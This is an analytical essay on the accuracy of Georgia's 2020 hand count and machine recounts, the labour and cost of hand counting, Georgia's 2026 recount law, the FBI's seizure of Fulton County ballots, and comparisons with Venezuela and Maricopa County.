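Errors can also cancel out in a county's total while remaining large in one precinct. In the home precinct of the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit over Georgia's voting system, the first machine count gave Trump 193 election-day votes, the hand count 243 and the recount 162. The first machine count and the hand count agreed on Biden's 88 votes and Jorgensen's 11. Their totals for Trump differed by exactly 50, which five extra stacks of ten ballots would produce, but according to Stark nobody has investigated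 the difference.

Raffensperger's office attributed the differences between the hand and machine counts to human error, which it said could reach 2% in hand counts. An error rate of 2% can't explain a 26% difference in one candidate's count in one precinct, unless a single large mistake caused it.

Errors that cancel out do not change who won, but they make the hand count look more precise than it was. The margin matched to within 0.0099% partly by luck. The mistakes found in Fulton, including the omitted sheets, involved roughly 7,000 votes in a county with a tenth of the state's ballots.

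Comparing each batch's hand count with its machine count would have exposed such errors. VotingWorks' staff checked incoming data for missing or duplicated batches but did not compare candidates' totals batch by batch. Georgia's audits have made that comparison since 2022, and in 2024 it covered more than 700,000 hand-counted ballots, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Certifies Presidential Election Following Comprehensive Audits* (2024).

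### Errors in the machine recount

The recount that followed was also an imperfect benchmark. Fulton's first attempt came out about 17,000 ballots short (Niesse, 2026, *Skeptics of 2020 election look for answers from FBI raid in Fulton*). Officials said dozens of batches had failed to load because staff gave them duplicate numbers, and those ballots were scanned again.

The recount then included some ballots more than once. Stark found two batches, scanned within about five minutes of each other, that began with the same 214 printed ballots in the same order. The write-in votes also matched, including one for Willie Nelson. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit listed 2,871 ballots that they believed the recount had included two or three times. Stark checked a random 100 of the hand-marked ones and confirmed that 98 had been included more than once.

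State investigators agreed in 2024 that Fulton had probably scanned more than 3,000 ballots twice, but could not confirm that the machines had counted them twice, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Stark seems to have the better evidence on the count, because the repeated images he checked appear in the voting system's ballot records, whose votes add up to the official totals.

Even so, Fulton's recount had 880 fewer presidential votes than its first count. If the recount included about 3,000 ballots twice, then nearly 4,000 votes from the first count must have been missing from it, or the first count also included duplicates. Stark found at least a dozen such duplicates in one precinct. Only the paper ballots could show which explanation is right, and the FBI seized them in January 2026.

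The first count left out some memory cards, the hand count had typing and labelling errors, and the recount scanned some ballots repeatedly. All three put Biden ahead, by between 11,779 and about 14,150 votes. Such different faults are unlikely to have produced the same wrong winner each time, provided the ballots themselves were right.

### Was it a risk-limiting audit?

The Carter Center describes the count as a risk-limiting audit with a risk limit of zero. The lower the limit, the more ballots auditors have to check, and at zero they check all of them. According to VotingWorks' report, the audit provided enough evidence that the state had reported the right winner, but did not confirm or correct the exact margin.

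Stark, who invented the method, rejected the label soon afterwards. In *Georgia's Hand Count of 2020 ballots was No Risk-Limiting Audit*, he accepted that the count had served a purpose but did not consider it a good audit. His 2024 paper explains why. Besides his usual objection to device-printed ballots, he argues that Georgia's counties had no procedures that could show that every valid ballot was counted exactly once. The audit also added up its own tallies incorrectly. Stark stresses that there is no evidence that the reported outcome was wrong, but argues that there is also none that it was right.

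Stark is right that Georgia's count should not be called a risk-limiting audit, and "full hand count" describes it better. A risk limit of zero means the audit is certain to correct a wrong outcome, which is true only if the counters have every valid ballot and nobody loses or repeats their tallies. In Georgia, an official accepted a batch that was 20 ballots short, and eleven of Fulton County's batch sheets were left out of the total. Nobody can calculate the chance that such a count would have let a wrong winner stand.

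The hand count is strong evidence that the scanners had the winner right, though it is a poor guide to the exact margin, so his claim that there is no evidence for the outcome goes too far. If the scanners had wrongly given Biden a lead of 12,000 votes, the hand counters would have had to make a net error of about the same size in the same direction to confirm it. They read the names on the paper and did not know the machine's figures for each batch. The mistakes that investigators found came from typing, labelling and haste, and there is no reason why those should match the scanners' errors.

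### Weaknesses the two counts shared

The dispute is also part of the lawsuit that forced Georgia to give up its paperless machines. The plaintiffs went on to challenge the ballot-marking devices that replaced those machines, because they want every voter to be able to mark a ballot by hand. Stark was one of their experts. In the *State Defendants' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2023), the state's lawyers argued that "numerous" audits and hand recounts had confirmed the devices' accuracy. Charlene McGowan, the secretary of state's general counsel, told the State Election Board in 2024 that "the paper ballot is the record of the vote," according to Rough Draft Atlanta's *Georgia oversight panel ruminates on 2020 election hiccups as 2024 showdowns loom* (2024).

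Whether the hand count supports the state depends on the fault in question.

| Fault | Machine count wrong? | Hand count wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner misreads marks or codes | Yes | No |
| Device prints the right name beside the wrong code | Yes | No |
| Staff forget to upload a memory card | Yes | No |
| Staff enter a batch sheet twice or not at all | No | Yes |
| Ballots stay stuck in a scanner | No | Yes, unless someone notices |
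| Device prints the wrong name and the wrong code | Yes | Yes |
| Someone adds, removes or swaps ballots before the first count | Yes | Yes |
| Officials accept ballots from people who could not legally vote | Yes | Yes |

As Stark points out, the audit never compared the code with the text on any individual ballot, but the totals are still informative. Scanners counted the codes and people counted the names, so codes that moved thousands of votes to one candidate would have made the two totals differ, unless errors in the hand count happened to hide the difference.

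The last row of the table bothered many Republican monitors. One asked whether the counters were checking signatures. They could not, because absentee voters sign the envelope, and election staff separate it from the ballot to keep the vote secret. Officials check eligibility before they accept a ballot, and counters cannot repeat that check later.

All three counts also shared a weakness in custody, because the same county offices stored the ballots and the seals could not rule out tampering. Fraud could have survived all three only if someone had put matching paper ballots in the boxes before the first scan, since ballots added or removed later would have made the hand count disagree with the machine counts.

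Misprinted ballots are the hardest fault to rule out. The Carter Center suggested that the close match between the counts should ease concerns about both the devices and the scanners. The match should ease concerns about the scanners and the codes, but not about misprinted names.

Over 3.6 million Georgians voted in person in 2020, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Secretary of State Certifies Election, Kraken Case Dismissed* (2020), and nearly all of them used ballot-marking devices. To turn a tie into a lead of 12,284 votes, faulty devices would have had to switch about 6,140 votes undetected, because each switched vote moves the margin by two. If 6.6% of affected voters noticed and told a poll worker, as in the Michigan experiment, the devices would have had to misprint about 6,580 ballots, and about 430 voters would have complained. That is fewer than three per county over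 more than two weeks of early voting and election day. Nobody has produced any sign that this happened, but Stark notes that Georgia had no procedure for logging or investigating such complaints.

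## Hand counting: accuracy, labour and cost

Georgia's 2020 hand count was useful largely because scanners had already counted the same ballots, so each count could expose mistakes in the other. When ballots are counted only by hand, there is no second total to check the result against.

| Role of the hand count | Count to compare it with | What people count | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only count | None | Every contest on every ballot | Gillespie County, Texas, in March 2024 |
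| An automatic second count | The scanners' count | Every ballot, in a close contest | Georgia's law of June 2026 |
| The end point of an audit | The scanners' count | Every ballot, in a contest that a sample cannot settle | Georgia's presidential contest in 2020 |

A county that replaces its scanners with a hand count therefore does not gain an independent check, because it goes from a machine count that people could test against the paper to a single count of the paper.

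Supporters of hand counting still have a point about common-mode failure, because a tired team's mistakes in one precinct don't affect the count in the next. But a county can have that protection and keep its scanners by hand-counting some of the ballots. Comparing the hand count with the scanners' totals also reveals the counters' mistakes.

### Where the 2% figure comes from

Georgia officials put the error rate of hand counts at up to 2%. *Post-Election Auditing* (Goggin, Byrne and Gilbert, 2012) found similar error rates in a laboratory experiment in which teams counted two contests on 120 ballots. Of the teams, 47% got at least one of the four candidates' totals wrong, and 40% miscounted the valid ballots. The average error in a candidate's total was 1.4%, ranging from 0.48% to 2.13% depending on the procedure and the type of ballot.

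Rice University's *Hand counts of votes may cause errors, says new Rice U. study* (2012) describes the two procedures. In "read-and-mark," one person reads the vote aloud, a second checks it against the ballot and stacks the ballots in tens, and two more keep the tally. In "sort-and-stack," three people without fixed jobs count one contest at a time, each with a tally sheet. The error rate was 0.5–1% for read-and-mark and up to 2% for sort-and-stack, so the figure Georgia's officials used is the worst result of the less accurate method.

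The university credited the division of labour, which might help because a misreading has to get past both the reader and the checker, and a tally error shows up when the two sheets differ. When ballots are sorted into piles, one put in the wrong pile counts for the wrong candidate unless somebody checks the pile again. In Georgia's 2020 procedure, a second person checked each reading, but workers still sorted the ballots into piles.

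A hand count with an error rate of 2% can still be useful when the margin is below 2%. Suppose a county has 100,000 ballots in 833 stacks of 120, and each stack's count shifts the margin by three votes towards one candidate or the other at random. Most of these errors would cancel, and the county's margin would typically be off by about 87 votes (three times the square root of 833), less than 0.1% of the ballots.

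That calculation fails if the mistakes favour one candidate or if a few of them are very large, like the batch sheets that Fulton County's staff entered twice or not at all. But it helps explain why real audits look so much more accurate than laboratory counts. In Georgia's November 2026 audit, about 0.02% of the votes checked on a million ballots differed from the machine count, according to Focal News. Touchscreens had printed most of those ballots, which made them easy to read, and overcounts and undercounts within a batch presumably cancelled out before anyone compared the totals.

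Counters' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In a smaller experiment, Goggin, Byrne and colleagues, in *Comparing the Auditability of Optical Scan, Voter Verified Paper Audit Trail (VVPAT)*, asked 28 volunteers, most of them about the age of a typical poll worker, to count 120 records alone. The records were ordinary scanner ballots, paper tapes or video images. People counting the scanner ballots got 65% of the counts right, even though the ballots were clean and clearly marked. The volunteers' confidence in a count had no relation to its accuracy, so a second count is a much better check than asking a team whether it is sure.

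### Original counts compared with recounts

Recounts give a better idea of how accurately people count in real elections. New Hampshire is useful to study because it holds many recounts and its towns use both hand counts and scanners. *Using Recounts to Measure the Accuracy of Vote Tabulations* (Ansolabehere and Reeves, 2004) includes 108 contests from 1946 to 1962, when people did both the first count and the recount. The two counts of a candidate's votes differed by an average of 0.83%.

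They then looked at the six contests that the state recounted after the 2002 general election. The average difference between the first count and the recount was 0.87% in towns that had first counted by hand and 0.56% in towns that had used scanners. The hand-count figure excludes the town of Bradford, where the first count was off by as much as 20%. Including Bradford raises it to 2.49%. The lower figure better represents the usual town, but a county that relies on a hand count alone also has to worry about errors as large as Bradford's, because nothing else would reveal them.

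Wisconsin held statewide recounts of its 2011 supreme court election and its 2016 presidential election. In *Learning from Recounts*, Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues compared both recounts with the original counts, separating places that had counted by hand from those that had used scanners.

| Recount | Error where people counted first | Error where scanners counted first |
|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, 2002, without Bradford | 0.87% | 0.56% |
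| New Hampshire, 2000–2004 | 1.98% | 0.95% |
| Wisconsin, 2011 | 0.28% | 0.15% |
| Wisconsin, 2016, counties that recounted by hand | 0.24% | 0.12% |

In every row the hand counts were less accurate, by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2. The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers treat the recount as the truth, although people carried out most of it. That assumption is reasonable, because recounts are slower and more closely watched than election-night counts, but it isn't certain. Many of the differences also came from clerical slips, such as copying a number wrongly, which can happen after either kind of count. And in the Wisconsin counties that used scanners for some or all of the 2016 recount, the pattern reversed, with an error of 0.06% in places that had first counted by hand and 0.14% in places that had first used scanners. Only 41 reporting units (wards or groups of wards) were in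 that hand-counted group, so I would not put much weight on the result, but it is a reason not to treat the ratio as constant.

Errors that cancel out are hard to see in statewide figures. In the 2016 recount, the ward-by-ward changes to the totals of candidates printed on the ballot added up to 5,071 votes, yet Donald Trump's lead moved by only 131. The difference was much larger for registered write-in candidates, at about 27%, because poll workers have to find and read each name, and some counties seem not to have done so. The recount also found votes that scanners had missed in Marinette County, where hundreds of voters had marked absentee ballots in ways the machines had trouble reading, for example in red ink.

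Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that scanners are more accurate than people on election night, but that officials should still audit both machine counts and hand counts.

### The labour in a long ballot

Teams in the 2012 experiment took 14 minutes to count the second contest on their 120 ballots, or seven seconds per ballot. This leaves out breaks, fetching and resealing boxes, and settling disputes. That rate gives the following totals for a county with 100,000 ballots.

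| Contests counted | Team-hours | Person-hours, teams of three | Person-hours, teams of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 583 | 778 |
| 30 | 5,833 | 17,500 | 23,333 |

To count 30 contests in two eight-hour days, the county would need between about 1,100 and 1,460 people. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would total $350,000 to $470,000, before room rental and supervisors. A scanner reads all 30 contests in one pass, so extra contests add almost no work. The work of hand counting grows with every contest, and a team that sorts ballots into piles has to handle all 100,000 sheets again for each contest.

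Longer ballots also produce more mistakes. In the experiment, 47% of teams got at least one of four totals wrong, which is consistent with each total having about a 15% chance of being wrong. At that rate, a team counting thirty contests with two candidates each would get about nine of the 60 totals wrong in every stack of 120 ballots. Supervisors could find those errors by comparing the totals with a machine count of each stack, but without a machine count they would have to count everything twice.

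Counting a single contest by hand takes one-thirtieth of the labour of counting the whole ballot, which is the practical reason to hand count contests that are close or selected for audit.

### Counties that tried it

Nye County, Nevada, set out in October 2022 to count its general-election ballots by hand alongside its scanners. Reporters watched two teams of five each spend about three hours on 50 ballots, recounting repeatedly when their tally sheets disagreed. At that rate of 15 person-hours per 50 ballots, 100,000 ballots would take 30,000 person-hours, somewhat above the estimate in the table.

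The Nevada Supreme Court soon stopped the count because, before election day, volunteers were reading votes aloud where observers could hear them. The county started again after the election. After one day, the clerk reported a gap of nearly 25% between the volunteers' count and the scanners' count, and blamed the volunteers. The scanners' count was the official one, so the gap did not affect the result.

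Republicans in Gillespie County, Texas, counted their March 2024 primary ballots only by hand. They finished counting about 8,000 ballots early the next morning. Party officials then found mistakes in the figures from nearly all of the county's 13 precincts. Checking the arithmetic on the tally sheets was enough to expose these mistakes, but it could not show whether a team had misread a ballot or put it on the wrong pile, and officials had no machine count to help them decide where to look.

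Shasta County, California, which has about 112,000 registered voters, planned a full hand count but did not carry it out. After the supervisors cancelled the county's voting machine contract in 2023, the county clerk, Cathy Darling Allen, wrote a plan of more than 80 pages and ran two mock elections. According to States United's *The Reality of Full Hand Counts*, she estimated that hand counting the 2024 presidential primary would cost $658,925 and need 375 extra workers, and that the general election would probably cost twice as much. California then banned full hand counts in regular elections with more than 1,000 registered voters.

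### Countries with short ballots

Many countries count by hand fairly easily, mostly because their ballots have fewer contests. A British voter marks one cross in a general election, and a German voter marks two. At seven seconds a ballot, one team would need about two hours to count a single contest at a polling station with 1,000 voters, so poll workers can finish the same evening. Party observers can watch the whole count, and a mistake at one station affects only that station's count.

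By 2017, Dutch poll workers had been counting paper ballots by hand for about a decade, since the Netherlands gave up its voting computers, but software was still used to add up the results from the polling stations. In February 2017, six weeks before a parliamentary election, the interior minister, Ronald Plasterk, announced that officials would do the adding by hand too, after reports of security weaknesses in the software and amid worries about foreign interference. This change is often described, slightly misleadingly, as a return to counting by hand.

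Officials could make that change at short notice because every polling station already wrote its totals on paper. A Dutch ballot has only one contest, though the sheet is very large, with 28 parties in 2017 and a long list of candidates under each. A US county with 30 contests could not adopt this arrangement as easily. Adding the totals by hand protects against bad software only if people add correctly, and comparing the hand and software totals would reveal more than either alone.

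### Georgia's law of June 2026

Georgia's new law, *SB 3EX* (Georgia General Assembly, 2026), requires a second count by hand when one of the top two contests is for a state office and the margin is within half a percentage point. The secretary of state must order the recount in every county within two business days of the certification deadline. The state pays a county's reasonable costs only if the county finishes within 17 days. If the recount shows that the original count was wrong, officials correct the returns and certify them again.

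Federal contests are exempt, including the US Senate race, which is often the one people most want to check. If that race headed the 2026 ballot, as it did in 2022, only the governor's contest could have qualified.

An earlier version would have required hand recounts of the top two contests in every election, whatever the margin, before local officials could certify the results (Homan, 2026). At the laboratory speed, this would have taken 49,000 to 65,000 person-hours for the 4.2 million ballots of November 2026. Georgia's association of election officials withdrew its support over the recount requirement. The House passed the narrower version by 94 votes to 79 and the Senate by 36 to 16, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Election bill clears Georgia legislature after final vote*. Governor Brian Kemp signed it on 25 June.

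The law also lets the state keep counting QR codes until 1 January 2028, according to the bill's text and the guide by Billard and Emerson. CBS News later gave the date as January 2027, probably confusing it with 31 January 2027, when a committee has to recommend a new voting system.

Legislators were under pressure to pass a new law before the ban on QR codes took effect. Victor Anderson, a Republican representative, warned that without one, all votes in the midterms might have to be hand-counted, the AP reported. Parsons (2026), writing as a Georgia legislator, pointed out that the 2024 law behind the ban did not call for hand counting. Raffensperger's plan to have software read the text would also have avoided hand counting, so Anderson was describing what might happen if that plan fell through. Hand counting 30 contests on 4.2 million ballots would have taken at least 735,000 person-hours.

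Supporters wanted a hand recount to increase confidence in the machines. Max Burns, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, said it would never be the primary count, only a second count when the scanners showed a close race. Opponents argued that hand counts are slower, more expensive and less accurate, and might delay results. Debra Bazemore, a Democratic representative, thought that the state's existing audits and recounts were enough and that a hand recount would give people a new way to cast doubt on legitimate results. Joseph Kirk, who runs elections in Bartow County, said that in his experience small changes in the totals make voters suspicious, and that in a hand count those changes usually come from the people counting.

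Kirk is right about where small changes come from, but Burns has the better argument for close contests. People reading the names may make more mistakes than scanners, but they do not share the scanners' faults.

The new section gives officials no method for deciding which count is wrong when the two produce different winners. In a contest with four million votes, half a percentage point is 20,000 votes. In 2020, the lead in the hand count differed from the first certified lead by 386 votes. Errors on that scale would matter only if the margin were hundreds of votes, or perhaps a couple of thousand. In such a contest, officials should find the batches where the counts differ and reread those ballots, instead of accepting the hand total because it came last.

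The recount clause also contains a drafting mistake. Read literally, it requires that the winner's margin "shall be not more than one-half of 1 percent." The Current (2026) reported that the Coalition for Good Governance, which campaigns against the QR codes, joked that legislators had outlawed larger victories. The next sentence of the bill makes the intention clear enough.

No contest triggered the clause in November 2026. Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governor's race by eight points, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Historic election reshapes Georgia's political future* (2026), and the state certified her win despite the wording. The closest result was in a state House race, which the hand-recount rule does not cover. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Upsets turn Georgia's House blue, but how blue remains to be seen* (2026) reported that the seat changed hands by 35 votes, that a recount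 was possible, and that Democrats might end up with a bare majority of 91 seats in the chamber.

Statewide recounts are rare. FairVote's *A Survey and Analysis of Statewide Election Recounts, 2000–2015* counted 27 in 4,687 general elections. Recounting a state House district takes far less labour than recounting a statewide contest. If 30,000 people voted in the district, one team working at the laboratory speed would need about 58 hours to count the contest by hand, so six teams could finish in a day or two.

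## Who holds the ballots, who can order a count and who believes it

A hand recount under Georgia's new law would work only if the county could show that the ballots were complete and unaltered, someone had the power to order the count and act on it, and the losing side had a reason to believe it. The custody of Fulton County's 2020 ballots is now in dispute. Venezuela's opposition had convincing paper evidence in 2024 but no power to enforce the result. In Arizona, a 2021 hand count confirmed the result but did not end the dispute over it.

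### How officials keep track of ballots

Election workers close each box of ballots with a numbered seal and write the number in a log. Whoever takes the box next checks that the seal is unbroken and its number matches the log, then signs for the box and notes the time. Officials also reconcile the number of ballots with the number of people who voted.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
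|---|---|---|
| Numbered seal | Someone has opened the box | Who opened it, or what they changed |
| Log | Who had the box at each moment | What that person did with it |
| Reconciliation | Someone has added or lost ballots | Someone has swapped ballots one for one |

Georgia's election director told the FBI that comparing totals would expose fraudulent absentee ballots added to the real ones, but not fraudulent ballots that replaced real ones, according to *Pitts v. United States of America* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, 2026). Only seals, logs and witnesses protect against a swap. In Fulton County's 2020 hand count, some auditors did not record the ballot bags' seal numbers, and some bags had no seals.

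Federal law requires officials to keep the records of a federal election for 22 months, and Georgia law requires 24 months. Georgia also separates the people who count ballots from the person who stores them. After the count, the election office gives the ballots to the clerk of the county's superior court, a separately elected official, who keeps them under seal.

Fulton still had its 2020 ballots in 2026 only because judges had ordered it to save them while lawsuits were pending, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Fulton County refuses to make 2020 ballots public despite new Georgia law*. The clerk had asked a court in June 2024 for permission to destroy them.

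### The FBI's seizure of Fulton's ballots

On 28 January 2026, FBI agents arrived at Fulton County's election warehouse with a search warrant. They learned that the court clerk controlled the section holding the ballots, got a second warrant for it and left with 653 boxes, according to the United States' *Response in Opposition to Petitioners' Amended Rule 41(g) Motion* (2026).

Kurt Olsen, President Trump's director of election security and integrity, had referred the matter to the FBI by 5 January. In 2020 Olsen worked with Texas's attorney general to urge the Supreme Court to overturn the election, according to CBS News' *Judge denies Fulton County's request to return 2020 ballots seized by FBI*.

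Hugh Raymond Evans, the agent who wrote the affidavit for the warrant, was investigating two possible crimes, failing to keep election records for the required 22 months and knowingly casting or counting false ballots. The table lists his main concerns alongside the innocent explanations, some of which he reported himself.

| What Evans reported | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Almost 18,000 ballot images from the machine recount were missing | A memory card may have failed, and officials counted the ballots, not the pictures |
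| Staff scanned some ballots more than once | The county called this human error, and the repeated ballots seemed to favour Trump |
| Nobody had properly signed the printed machine totals for 315,000 ballots, and a few machines had printed the totals of many others | Staff moved memory cards from early-voting machines to other machines after the polls closed |
| Some absentee ballots had no folds, including 107 in one batch with identical votes | Staff copy damaged ballots onto fresh ones, and some overseas ballots arrive unfolded |
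| Some batch totals in the hand count were wrong | Staff made typing and labelling mistakes |

These explanations do not account for the 107 identical ballots that two witnesses remembered. But state investigators examined about 1,000 absentee ballots from batches that witnesses had identified and found no illegitimate ones.

Evans wrote that the problems would be crimes if they were intentional. Law professor Clark Cunningham called this "nothing but suspicion and conjecture" in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Unsealed documents in Fulton raid show FBI relied on election skeptics* (2026). NPR (2026) found that Evans had left out state investigators' findings that undercut many of the suspicions.

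### Why a judge let the government keep them

Fulton County sued to get the ballots back, asking in its *Petitioners' Amended Motion for Return of Property* (2026) for the originals, every copy and a detailed account of how the FBI had handled the boxes. Its lawyers argued that the FBI had taken the only copy of the records without evidence that anyone had acted intentionally, that the five-year limit for prosecuting either crime had passed, and that the Justice Department had used a criminal warrant to get around its own slower civil lawsuit for the same records.

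The Justice Department replied that the county was the wrong party to sue, because the clerk had held the ballots. It argued that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures, protects people, not counties, and that agents do not need proof of intent to get a warrant. It also said it was not investigating whether Biden had won.

Judge J.P. Boulee ruled for the government on 6 May. Before anyone has been charged, a federal court can order the return of seized property only in exceptional cases. The most important factor is whether the government showed "callous disregard" for the owner's constitutional rights, which is much harder to prove than that a warrant was weak.

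Boulee found the affidavit "defective in some respects." Evans had presented an unfinished recount total as though the county had reported it as final. He had also cited a ballot image file with a 2024 modification date without explaining that state staff might have renamed it. But Evans had included at least 20 pieces of information that weakened his case, and Boulee did not think he had lied.

The county also failed to persuade Boulee that it needed the original ballots. The government had given it digital copies, and the clerk had earlier wanted to destroy the originals. When the FBI took them, the county's elections director said the agents could "make paper airplanes" out of them.

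Boulee noted that the county had no evidence that anyone had manipulated or disclosed the records since the seizure. Such evidence would be hard for the county to get, because the FBI had the boxes and the county could not inspect them. He also reasoned that the seizure could not have interfered with an election held five years earlier, but that would not apply if agents took ballots during a count or an audit. The AP reported that the Justice Department demanded the 2024 ballots of Wayne County, Michigan, in April, so the government's interest already extends beyond 2020.

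He left the county one possible argument, that keeping the records for a long time without bringing charges could itself amount to callous disregard. The government had held them for just over three months when he ruled. By late November it had held them for ten months and assigned about 260 analysts to the case but charged nobody, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge orders Fulton County to give 2020 records to State Election Board* (2026).

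### The dispute over the copies

The Trump-aligned majority on Georgia's State Election Board also sought the records, subpoenaing them in November 2024. Judge Robert McBurney ruled in December 2025 that the board could have them if it paid the cost, which the county put at nearly $400,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Judge keeps alive subpoenas of Fulton County's 2020 election records* (2025). The FBI took the boxes before anyone had paid.

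On 24 November 2026 another state judge, Kelly Lee Ellerbe, ordered the county to give the board an unredacted set of the FBI's digital copies by 5 p.m. the next day. She let board members, staff and their experts use the copies but barred them from showing the records to anyone else, according to Scripps News' *Georgia's Fulton County ordered to give copy of 2020 election records*. The county appealed and won a stay on 25 November, according to WSB-TV's *Fulton County wins emergency stay in fight over unredacted 2020 election records* (2026).

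The county says handing over the copies could violate voters' right to a secret ballot. A Princeton researcher showed in 2026 how AI could exploit a weakness in Georgia's voting system to work out, with high confidence, how some people had voted. The county also cites a federal ruling against disclosing extensive information about election workers. Federal prosecutors had sought such information with a grand jury subpoena. A court quashed the subpoena in July, and the prosecutors plan to appeal, according to Law360's *Feds Turn To 11th Circ. In Battle For Ga. Election Workers' Info*.

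Salleigh Grubbs, a Republican on the board, said the board had several cases it could never investigate properly without the records. Homan reported in *Judge orders Fulton County to turn over 2020 election records* that Saira Draper, a Democratic state representative, doubted the board could find anything that hundreds of FBI analysts had missed. The board's chair, John Fervier, also opposes the effort and called it a waste of money.

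Ellerbe required the county and the clerk to ensure that the board's copies matched what the FBI had delivered. Neither has vouched for the accuracy or completeness of the FBI's records, according to CBS News' *Judge orders Fulton County to turn over 2020 election records*. If the order survives the appeal, the board will investigate Fulton using scans that only the FBI can check against the paper ballots.

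### What the ballots can still prove

Trump lost the 2020 contest, and he now heads the government that holds the ballots. His opponents would have little reason to doubt an FBI announcement that the ballots matched the 2020 counts, because the finding would contradict his claims. If the FBI instead announced that it had found forged ballots, the county could reply that someone had put them in the boxes after January 2026, and the ballots alone could not settle that argument.

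Records made before the seizure could help show whether ballots were altered. Fulton's scanners took pictures of the ballots in 2020, and activists and researchers have had copies of many of those pictures for years. An altered ballot would no longer match its picture, and nobody could quietly change every copy. The ballots could also be compared with the hand count's batch sheets and the machine totals. But almost 18,000 recount images are missing, and the county failed to keep most of the images of in-person ballots from the first count.

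Pictures also cannot settle questions about the paper itself, such as whether a ballot was ever folded or marked with a stamp. The affidavit's most serious allegation concerns unfolded ballots, and investigators would have to examine the originals to test it.

A Georgia law that took effect in January 2025 required counties to make high-resolution copies of ballots on request. Fulton County refused to do this for its 2020 ballots because the state's website did not show images from that election. If it had made the scans and published a digital fingerprint of the files, it could now check the FBI's copies against them without making the ballots public. In future seizures, a judge could keep the originals in the court's custody and require both sides to be present whenever anyone opens a box.

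### Venezuela's tally sheets

In the presidential election of 28 July 2024, Venezuela's opposition avoided the custody problem by collecting its own copies of the vote tallies. Venezuelans vote on touchscreens that also print a paper slip, which the voter drops into a box. When the polls close, each machine prints a tally sheet, and party witnesses are entitled to a copy. The opposition organised volunteers across the country to collect and scan these copies.

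The electoral council, which government allies controlled, declared that President Nicolás Maduro had beaten Edmundo González by about 52% to 43%. It blamed a cyberattack for delays and never published results for individual voting machines. The opposition put its tally sheets online. The Associated Press decoded the QR codes on sheets from 79% of the machines and counted 6.89 million votes for González and 3.13 million for Maduro.

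These sheets were enough to show who had won, even though a fifth of the full set was missing. If the other machines recorded votes at the same rate, they held about 2.7 million, so González, who was already 3.76 million ahead, would have won even if all of those votes had gone to Maduro. The council also credited González with only 5.3 million votes nationwide, about 1.6 million fewer than on the sheets the opposition had published.

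Maduro's government called the sheets forgeries. A panel of UN experts examined a small sample and found that they had the security features of the official originals. The Carter Center, which had sent observers, said the election could not be considered democratic.

The sheets were printouts of the machines' counts, so a machine that miscounted would have printed a wrong sheet. Finding the error would have required a hand count of the paper slips, and the authorities held the boxes. This weakness in the sheets as evidence did not help Maduro, because his side was disputing what the machines had reported and could have released the council's own machine-by-machine results to prove its case.

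González did not take office despite the paper records. Venezuela's supreme court, which was loyal to the government, upheld Maduro's victory in August, a judge issued a warrant for González's arrest, and he fled to Spain. Maduro began a new term on 10 January 2025. US forces captured him in January 2026, but power passed to his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, rather than to González.

The sheets still gave Venezuelans and foreign governments strong evidence of who had won, and several governments refused to recognise Maduro because of them. The opposition placed originals in a vault at Panama's national bank, beyond the reach of the Venezuelan authorities. The paper made the error detectable, in the terms Rivest and Wack use for voting software, but nobody with the power to correct it was willing to.

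Georgia's paper ballots worked as a check partly because officials were willing to act on them. On 2 January 2021, Trump telephoned Secretary of State Brad Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, and asked him to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Biden's certified lead. Raffensperger refused, citing the counts.

### The hand count in Maricopa County

Arizona's Senate also ordered a hand count of the 2020 election, but ran it very differently from Georgia's. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, had already hand-counted a sample of its ballots and found no discrepancies with the machine count. Republican Senate leaders then obtained all 2.1 million ballots and the county's voting machines by subpoena.

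| | Georgia, November 2020 | Maricopa County, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | The secretary of state, under a rule made before the election | Republican leaders of the state Senate, after certification |
| Who ran it | County election offices | Cyber Ninjas, a security company new to election audits |
| Who paid | Mostly public bodies | Mostly groups that supported Trump |
| How long it took | Six days | About five months from the first count to the report |
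| Change in Biden's lead | 497 votes lower than the corrected machine count | 360 votes higher than the county's count |

The head of Cyber Ninjas had promoted claims that the election was stolen. On the first day, a reporter noticed that workers were using blue pens. Scanners can read blue ink as a vote, so the company had to replace the pens. Ballots passed the counters on turntables, and other workers photographed the paper under magnification, partly to check a rumour that forged ballots containing bamboo had come from Asia. The company changed its procedures during the count.

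In a June 2021 report for States United, Barry Burden, a political scientist, and Trey Grayson, a Republican former secretary of state of Kentucky, concluded that the review did not meet the standards of a proper recount or audit. The county also lost custody of its machines. Arizona's secretary of state warned that nobody could be sure what the contractors had done to them, and the county spent almost $3 million replacing them.

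The company that ran the review reported in September 2021 that Biden had won. That result carries some weight because the review's sponsors had hoped for the opposite, but the counting procedures were so loose that it is weak evidence of the exact totals. The report also listed tens of thousands of ballots as questionable. County officials explained nearly all of them as normal, but Trump cited the report as proof of fraud. In March 2026 the FBI subpoenaed records of a Maricopa audit.

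Georgia's count had its own mistakes, including the batches that Fulton's staff entered twice, but outsiders could find them because the state published the batch totals and the sheets. Officials had also set the audit rule before anyone knew who would lose.

### Whether audits persuade the losing side

Most surveys suggest that people judge an election largely by whether their candidate won. The Pew Research Center found in November 2020 that 94% of Biden's voters thought officials had run the elections well across the country, compared with 21% of Trump's. After Trump won in 2024, 93% of his voters and 84% of Kamala Harris's thought so. Michael Sances and Charles Stewart found the same gap between winners' and losers' voters in surveys going back to 2000 (*Partisanship and confidence in the vote count*, 2015).

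Georgia's three counts and the Maricopa review do not seem to have changed many minds. In polls by the Washington Post and the University of Maryland, the share of Republicans who considered Biden's election legitimate fell from 39% in December 2021 to 31% two years later. But Trump kept claiming fraud throughout that period, and the share might have fallen further without the audits.

In an experiment described in *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues showed 2,000 Americans descriptions of audits and varied the details. Who conducted the audit and how officials announced it mattered more to people's confidence than the size of the discrepancy it found. Democrats and Republicans reacted to audits in much the same way.

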